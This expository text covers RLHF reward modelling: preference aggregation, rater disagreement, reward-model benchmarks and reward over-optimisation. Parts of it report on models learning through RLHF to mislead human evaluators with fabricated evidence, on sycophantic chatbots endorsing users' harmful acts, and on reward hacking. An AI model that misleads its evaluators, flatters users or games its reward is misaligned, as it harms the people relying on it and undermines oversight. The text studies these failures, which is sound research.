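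The 60% in this example could make A come top by lying. If they claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% while A's stayed at 60%. Voting theorists have long known about this weakness of Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues cite it as a reason labellers might misreport their preferences to influence a chatbot. This is more of a concern with users who rate a chatbot they rely on than with contractors who have no stake in the answers.

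Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers by average value even when people disagree, provided the disagreement acts like random noise that is independent from answer to answer and has the same spread for each. The method fails when people disagree more about one answer than about its rivals. The average also may not be the right target, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences determine the ranking, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider dangerous. Developers have to decide how to weigh people against each other, and when they fit a single score, they make that decision without anyone discussing it.

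The team tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which labellers judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The training input didn't include which criterion was used for each pair. The team then compared reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. One trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and one trained on both preferred it 25% of the time.

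Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut the rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. They measured only which answers the reward models scored higher and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

### When rankings go round in a circle

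Averages can also hide a pattern that no set of scores could represent. Take three labellers with these rankings:

- The first ranks the answers A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose that, of three raters comparing answers A, B and C, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. No three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69, the same as if the preferences were coin tosses, although a model that took both answers as input together could reach 0.64. When the scores are equal, the best policy is the reference model.

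*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this built-in consistency a decisive disadvantage of score-based models, because real preferences can form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids scores by training a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people will choose. It then looks for a policy whose answers no other policy's would beat more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

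In the circular case, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Any single answer has a win rate of exactly 50% against this policy, because it ties with itself, beats one of the other answers two times in three and loses to the other two times in three. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave C.

The equilibrium also changes the earlier result with three answers. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so the Nash policy always gives A, even though B had the highest Bradley–Terry score. Adding a weak third draft no longer changes which of the other two wins. But the equilibrium does not help the minority with a lot at stake. With only A and B to choose from, it always gives A, whether the other 40% lose one point or three as a result. A preference model still learns only from choices, which do not show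 how much people lose.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use, particularly for subjective judgements, of language models that compare two answers and write out reasons before choosing one.

### How often raters agree

These cases matter because labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the separate test group reached 77%. Labellers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found agreement ranging from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labellers and how hard the comparisons were. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so expertise did not remove the disagreement.

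Newer figures vary more, and much of the variation comes from the subject being judged. In *RMB* (2024), student raters agreed on 86% of judgements about harmlessness but only 70% about helpfulness. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on general prompts. Agreement is lower on emotional and social questions. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, the three raters agreed on the better answer 58% of the time on average, and one pair agreed slightly less often than chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people chose among four labels, and all three chose the same label for 39% of items. That works out at about 57% agreement between any two of them, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

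People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between two labellers would remain if one person did all the labelling.

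An agreement rate also depends on which answers people compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research answers, found much higher agreement when the researchers limited the comparison to three systems of clearly different quality than when they included several similar ones. A drop from 73% to 58% between two projects may therefore reflect answers that are closer in quality as much as a vaguer question. Labelling also gets harder as a chatbot improves, if its drafts become more similar in quality.

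Disagreement among labellers limits a reward model's accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which they agree. Suppose two labellers picked at random agree 73% of the time. If every pair of answers is equally contentious, each labeller sides with the majority 84% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 84%. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the highest possible score is 73%. InstructGPT's reward model scored 72%, so it could have been anywhere from about one to twelve points below the limit.

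### How accurate reward models are

Benchmarks avoid some of this noise by using pairs with a defensible right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had typed into chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random scores would succeed 25% of the time. The bad answers contain factual errors, break an explicit instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", get the mathematics wrong, mishandle a harmful request or go off topic.

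A final group of prompts has many correct answers. When asked to name a colour of the rainbow, a chatbot may answer red or green, and a good reward model should give both similar scores, higher than that of any wrong answer. A reward model that scored red much higher than the other colours would train the chatbot to say red every time.

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84%. It scored 98% on staying on topic, 97% on safety, 85% on factual accuracy, 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored higher on mathematics (90%) but lower on average (80%).

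Scores have risen further on RM-Bench, another benchmark, which tests whether a reward model still prefers the correct answer when the wrong one has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces figures in which an older 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 89% on the easy comparisons but 42% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 98% and 94%. So at least some of reward models' mistakes come from their training data, and better data can fix them.

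Newer benchmarks focus on what these tests leave out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several for particular subjects and one for long documents, which varies the length of the answer and the position of the error.

Accuracy is lower where the right choice depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) took questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from people whose individual wishes were on record. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided them. The highest accuracy in picking the answer that met the wishes, in any of the three subjects, was 76%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. Human raters rated the answers that avoided the wishes somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at about 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9, so even 76% may overstate how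 well the models recognised personal preferences.

In the main test, the reward models were not given the user's history, which is another case of hidden context. A model given only the prompt and the answer has to produce the same score for every user, so the score cannot be right for two people who want different things. Ma and colleagues found that adding the raw history made standard reward models worse, probably because they had not been trained to use it.

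### Why accuracy is not enough for training

A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it works for best-of-n, where it is used to pick the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Most of those tasks have answers that a program can check, so the figure is weaker evidence about advice or cover letters.

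With reinforcement learning, however, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better chatbots. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Those with scores from 50 to 69 produced about equally good chatbots, provided they were built from the same family of models as the policy. Some with higher scores but built from a different family hardly improved the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

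*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning needs a reward model to score answers far enough apart, as well as in the right order. Accuracy measures only the order. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get nearly the same reward, training has almost no signal to improve the policy.

Razin and colleagues measure the separation by reward variance. For a given prompt, this is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. In the cover letter example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give a variance of 0.45 under the reference model. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 rank the letters identically but give a variance of 0.0045. Multiplying these rewards by ten would restore the variance to 0.45, but rescaling would not help a reward model whose large differences are between answers the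 policy rarely writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put all rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance in reward across the policy's answers. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound also applies to raising true quality. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore be arbitrarily slow to train on, while one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy already writes occasionally. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. The speed comparisons assume a simplified policy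 with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

To test this on real language models, Razin and colleagues needed a measure of true quality that they could compute, so they let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stand in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of answers from the policy itself and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by taking ArmoRM's own scores and squeezing them together without changing their order. Each was then used to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Four of the six had these properties:

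| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward model with the perfect ranking raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's unsqueezed scores.

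Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues say that the negative sign for accuracy would not hold in general. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not the largest gains in true quality. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, and accuracy affects whether the changes are useful. Best-of-n takes no training steps and uses only the ranking, which is consistent with the closer match that Malik and colleagues found for that method. They did not measure variance, though, so variance may not be what separated their good reward models from their bad ones.

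The table also shows how much a reward model's accuracy depends on whose answers it scores. The model trained only on the dataset's answers judged 76% of pairs of those answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. During reinforcement learning it scores only the policy's answers, which change with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers would not generally solve this. If a reward model cannot match human judgement everywhere, training finds the best fit for the answers in its training data, and that is usually no longer the best fit once the policy's answers change.

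## Quality, preference and approval are different things

A reward model predicts which answer labellers will choose. Even if its predictions were always correct, the chosen answer might not be the better one, depending on what "better" means. The labellers who liked the museum shop letter did not know that it included an invented job, but the applicant would know and might like the letter anyway.

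### Five meanings of a good answer

Someone who calls a chatbot's answer good may mean any of these things:

- It is correct, so its claims are true and its reasoning holds up.
- It is useful for the task the person wanted help with.
- The person likes it at once.
- The person would endorse it on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and having time to think.
- It is beneficial over time, so the person ends up better off because of it.

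Three cases show how quality, preference and approval can differ. A traveller asks how long she can stay in a country without a visa, and the chatbot gives a confident wrong answer. A smoker asks whether cutting down to three cigarettes a day has made the habit safe, and the chatbot tells him it has not. Someone plans to put his savings into a café whose rent would exceed its likely takings, and the chatbot calls the plan inspired.

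| | Confident wrong answer | Unwelcome medical truth | Flattery of a weak plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | No |
| Useful for the task | No | Yes | No |
| Liked at once | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Endorsed on reflection | No | Usually | No |
| Beneficial over time | No | If the smoker acts on it | No |

In most everyday requests, such as correcting the spelling in a letter, all five agree. The other four can also conflict with one another. An accurate list of grammar rules is correct but does not improve a cover letter. The invented gallery job could be useful in the narrow sense that it might win the applicant an interview. A student who fully understands the consequences may endorse a chatbot that writes her essays and still learn less than she would without it.

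A preference is a choice between answers, while approval is a judgement of one answer, so a rater can prefer one of two bad drafts of a letter without approving of either. RLHF usually uses preferences, which raters give right after reading the answers. These preferences come closest to measuring which answer people like immediately, although good instructions and careful raters can bring them closer to measuring correctness.

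### Which difficulties money would solve

People often say that nobody can measure the quality of a chat answer. They may mean any of four different problems, and a bigger budget helps much more with some than with others.

People may disagree about what quality is. One careers adviser would describe a summer job at a till as "retail experience" in a cover letter, and another would call that misleading. Paying a thousand people to judge the letter would show how many take each side, but the chatbot's developer would still have to choose a standard.

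In other cases, the standard is clear but too expensive to apply. A tax lawyer may need an hour to tell whether advice about an inheritance is right. Money solves most of this problem by paying for experts, time and checking tools, but it doesn't help when no available expert can judge the answer.

Sometimes the result of a chatbot's advice appears only later. The applicant hears from the museum within weeks, but the café owner may not know for a year or two whether he should have opened. A developer can pay to follow up with users, preferably in a randomised experiment, because many things besides the advice affect whether a café survives. But the developer still has to wait for the results, and will probably have replaced the model by then.

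An answer can be good for one person and bad for another. A blunt list of faults may help a confident writer but discourage a nervous one. Developers can pay for more information about each user so that the chatbot can answer them differently, but they would still have to decide how one set of scores should weigh people who want incompatible things, such as a majority with little at stake and a minority with a lot.

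### The argument from comparisons to benefit

A developer who trains on comparisons and expects users to benefit relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Raters can tell which of two answers is better.
2. Their choices report what they can tell.
3. Their choices match what users want.
4. What users want is good for them.

None of these premises has to hold every time. If raters sometimes pick the worse answer at random, collecting more comparisons will average out the mistakes. But if their mistakes consistently favour one kind of answer, such as confident ones, more data won't remove the bias, and optimisation can magnify it. Evidence against a premise therefore matters most when it shows a consistent bias.

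### Errors that raters miss

A confident tone biases people's judgements of an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, and another to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who could not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

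| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 answers for each tone, so chance could partly explain the differences between them, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

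The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That left little time to check two product descriptions.

Raters can also favour flattering answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. Crowdworkers without internet access compared two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest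 misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above an explained correction 45% of the time.

This was a deliberately severe test, because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, and a user who believes it has more reason to like being told that it is true.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF itself makes errors harder to spot. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried a task-specific reward model and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward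 model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This roughly imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

The team then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who could program. These evaluators judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

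| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

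For a while this study was the best-known evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not distinguish a true argument from a false one.

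Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments, but they note that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check everything either.

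That reply has some merit. The experiment suggests that when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts, training makes answers sound more convincing, because little else can raise the reward. It does not show that RLHF normally makes a model more misleading. Even so, people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained. In some chat requests, including the museum shop letter, the policy and the reward model also lack the facts.

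The best defence of raters' judgement is that all these experiments put them in poor conditions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more than 40% of wrong answers to the questions even before any RLHF, so three minutes was already too short. Experts with search tools and plenty of time would catch many of these errors. More money can therefore solve this problem, at least for answers that someone can check.

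### What a single choice leaves out

Raters may notice a fault and still give it little weight. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers while a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less.

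Raters' judgments also depend on what they have just been asked. Raters who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight. A developer could therefore make raters' choices more informative by asking them to check the facts first. This costs more per comparison and directs attention only to the faults on the list.

Even if raters report their judgement faithfully, the reward model may learn to reward something else, such as length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three kinds of data: human judgements of long answers, upvotes on a technical forum and machine-generated preferences about conversations. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. These rises accounted for only 2% of the total gain on the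 human judgements, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the forum data. The rest came from longer answers.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the human-judged questions, the resulting model had a win rate of 56% over the starting model, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, it did slightly better than ordinary RLHF. Language models stood in for human judges in these comparisons, and they may favour longer answers.

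RLHF taught the models to do more than pad their answers. Answers to the human-judged questions averaged 118 tokens after training with the length rule, compared with 100 before training and 230 after ordinary RLHF. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens but brought no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

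People's choices do not seem to explain the whole effect. Raters in these datasets preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores on the human-judged questions correlated with length at 0.72. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch for several features. They rewrote answers to be longer, more like lists, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and tried to keep everything else the same. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those for jargon and for vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

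With only three raters, some of this disagreement must be noise. The four reward models also shared the same training data, so another dataset might have given different results. But noise alone would not make people slightly disfavour these features while the models rewarded them. In these cases the raters' judgements were better than the reward models' scores, so a developer who blamed the raters would miss the fault in the reward models.

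Attempts to remove the preference for length have since overcorrected in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The models chose between a wrong answer and a correct one of about 170 words, then between the wrong answer and the correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2020 to 2026 that finds reward scores correlated with length regardless of the quality of the content.

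The preference for confidence has been more persistent. All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right.

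### Whose choices they are

Raters are usually not the people who will use the answer, so even if they judge it well and report their judgement faithfully, that judgement may not match what users want. The evidence on sycophancy shows that preferences depend heavily on who is choosing.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer crowdworkers had chosen. It was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage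 points.

A preference for agreement is not always a fault, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues took this into account when they re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026). They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

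| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as users | Visitors to a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This weakens the explanation that chatbots flatter people because raters reward flattery. Chatbot Arena was the exception, and the preference there was also stronger when more was at stake. The three datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who was choosing. Still, a developer who trained on one of them could not assume that other people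 shared its raters' preferences.

Other parts of the process also contribute to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile just before the question, without further training, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

The best argument for using contractors' ratings is that their tastes may be fairly typical. A separate test group liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as its labellers did, though the test group were also contractors. A developer can avoid relying on contractors' tastes by asking users directly, as Chatbot Arena does, but the chatbot's quality then depends more on whether what users want is good for them.

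### When people prefer advice that may harm them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

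The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair". After the live chats, people who had received affirmation felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 50% contained an apology or admission of fault after affirming replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

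If these participants had been supplying training data, their ratings would have favoured the affirming chatbot. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they do not establish that anyone was worse off a year later. They also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that disapproved of them. Some of the people who described a real conflict may also have been in the right, in which case affirmation was the correct answer.

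People usually know more about their own lives than a developer does, and a chatbot that overrides their wishes for their own good could do more harm than one that flatters them. The smoker should get an honest answer, but he has a right to keep smoking. Developers could still ask users again after a month whether the advice helped, which would bring the measure closer to what users endorse on reflection. However, users who never discover that the advice was bad would still rate it highly.

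### What preferences get right

Preferences are still some evidence of quality. Raters choose truthful answers more often than false ones when other things are equal, and they usually prefer an explained correction to flattery. A developer who measured only immediate preference would learn a lot about which answers ignore the question, ramble or refuse for no reason.

Optimising for human preferences can also improve accuracy on tasks with a right answer. The clearest example here is Chandna and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on two-option questions rose from 49%, which is about chance, to 72%. The reward model had learned from general human preferences, not from an answer key. The model may already have been able to read the passages, and RLHF may mainly have taught it to use that ability, but the learned reward still pushed it towards correct answers. The success of reward models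 at best-of-n on mostly checkable tasks also supports this conclusion.

Preferences seem most informative about obvious faults. Early chatbots had many of these, so the answer people preferred was usually better in the other senses too. Immediate preference is a much weaker guide when two answers are both fluent and relevant, and differ only in a fact that takes ten minutes to check or in whether they tell the user something unwelcome. The early successes of RLHF are therefore less reassuring about today's chatbots than they might appear.

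### Whether preferences are the right target

The discussion so far has treated preferences as an imperfect measure of something else. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether developers should aim at preferences at all. They challenge three assumptions behind what they describe as the dominant approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

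The museum shop applicant shows why someone might doubt the first. She wants the job, and she thinks lying is wrong. A single score treats these as two amounts to trade off, so a sufficiently attractive job would justify the lie. But she may think honesty rules out some application letters, however well they would work. Her choice between two drafts would not show that she had refused to consider one of them.

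Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit an AI system's role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate. A careers adviser, for instance, should not invent past jobs for a client, even one who would be pleased and would never get caught. The museum, as the employer, would also have a say in the standards. Employers don't compare drafts of cover letters, so those comparisons leave out their interests unless a rater happens to consider them.

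Defenders of preferences can answer that a standard everyone accepts is one that everyone prefers after thinking about it, which would make the proposal a better way of collecting preferences rather than an alternative to them. The proposal also faces the first of the four difficulties, because the people negotiating the standard may never agree. Even if they do, someone still has to judge whether each answer meets the standard, and that person can miss an error stated confidently as easily as any other rater. The proposal would, however, have raters say which letter a good careers adviser would have written instead of which one they liked better.

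## What happens when the learned reward is pushed too far

Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any that labellers compared. The answers usually improve at first, but if training goes on, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Pushing the learned reward too far leads to over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. According to Interconnects, Schulman defined it in a 2023 talk as what happens when the true objective first gets better and then gets worse as training improves the proxy. It can happen with any proxy reward, including a list of written criteria.

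Suppose a reward model has learned that people usually prefer cover letters that mention a specific achievement. The policy learns to mention one, and its letter for a museum shop job improves. With more training, it mentions one achievement in every sentence, then two, until the applicant has no more achievements to mention. The reward model may still score each new letter above the last.

Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks quality. Testing on held-back prompts therefore catches overfitting but can miss over-optimisation, unless the developer also uses another measure of quality.

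### A chain of approximations

Schulman described a chain of approximations, each of which adds its own error. One is the use of contractors' choices to stand in for what users need. Lambert questions how far a developer can get by optimising for those choices when it wants to meet users' needs. In the museum example, the labellers chose the letter with the invented job, so this approximation had already failed before anyone trained a reward model.

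The reward model then stands in for the labellers. Approximation error arises when no setting of the model's parameters could reproduce their choices, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score cannot represent. Estimation error arises when the model fits chance patterns in its training sample. If the only two letters that mentioned a dog both happened to win, the model may give higher scores to letters that mention dogs.

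Training the policy adds optimisation error, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 9* as training too hard against the reward model. In machine learning, the term more often means nearly the opposite, that training has not found the best policy for its objective.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in *Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience* (1975), warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording Keith Hoskin published in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers need to know how far they can optimise a measure before it stops being useful, and neither version predicts that.

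### Finding the turning point

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarising policies against one early reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. They then asked human labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

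They also tried best-of-n with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. A learned reward can therefore be a better target than a simple formula and still fail when optimised too far.

Each point on such a curve needs many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters on these labels, then optimised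 policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations. In the table, a sets the early gain and c sets how strongly the curve bends down, and both differ between the two methods. Setting each formula's slope to zero gives its peak.

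| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d × (a − c × d) | d × (a − c × log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2c) | exp(a/c − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4c) | c × exp(a/c − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

In best-of-n with made-up coefficients of a = 1 and c = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers, nearly 150 times as many, raises the KL divergence to 9 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

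Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than fitting the formula to all the data afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula has a known fault at d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

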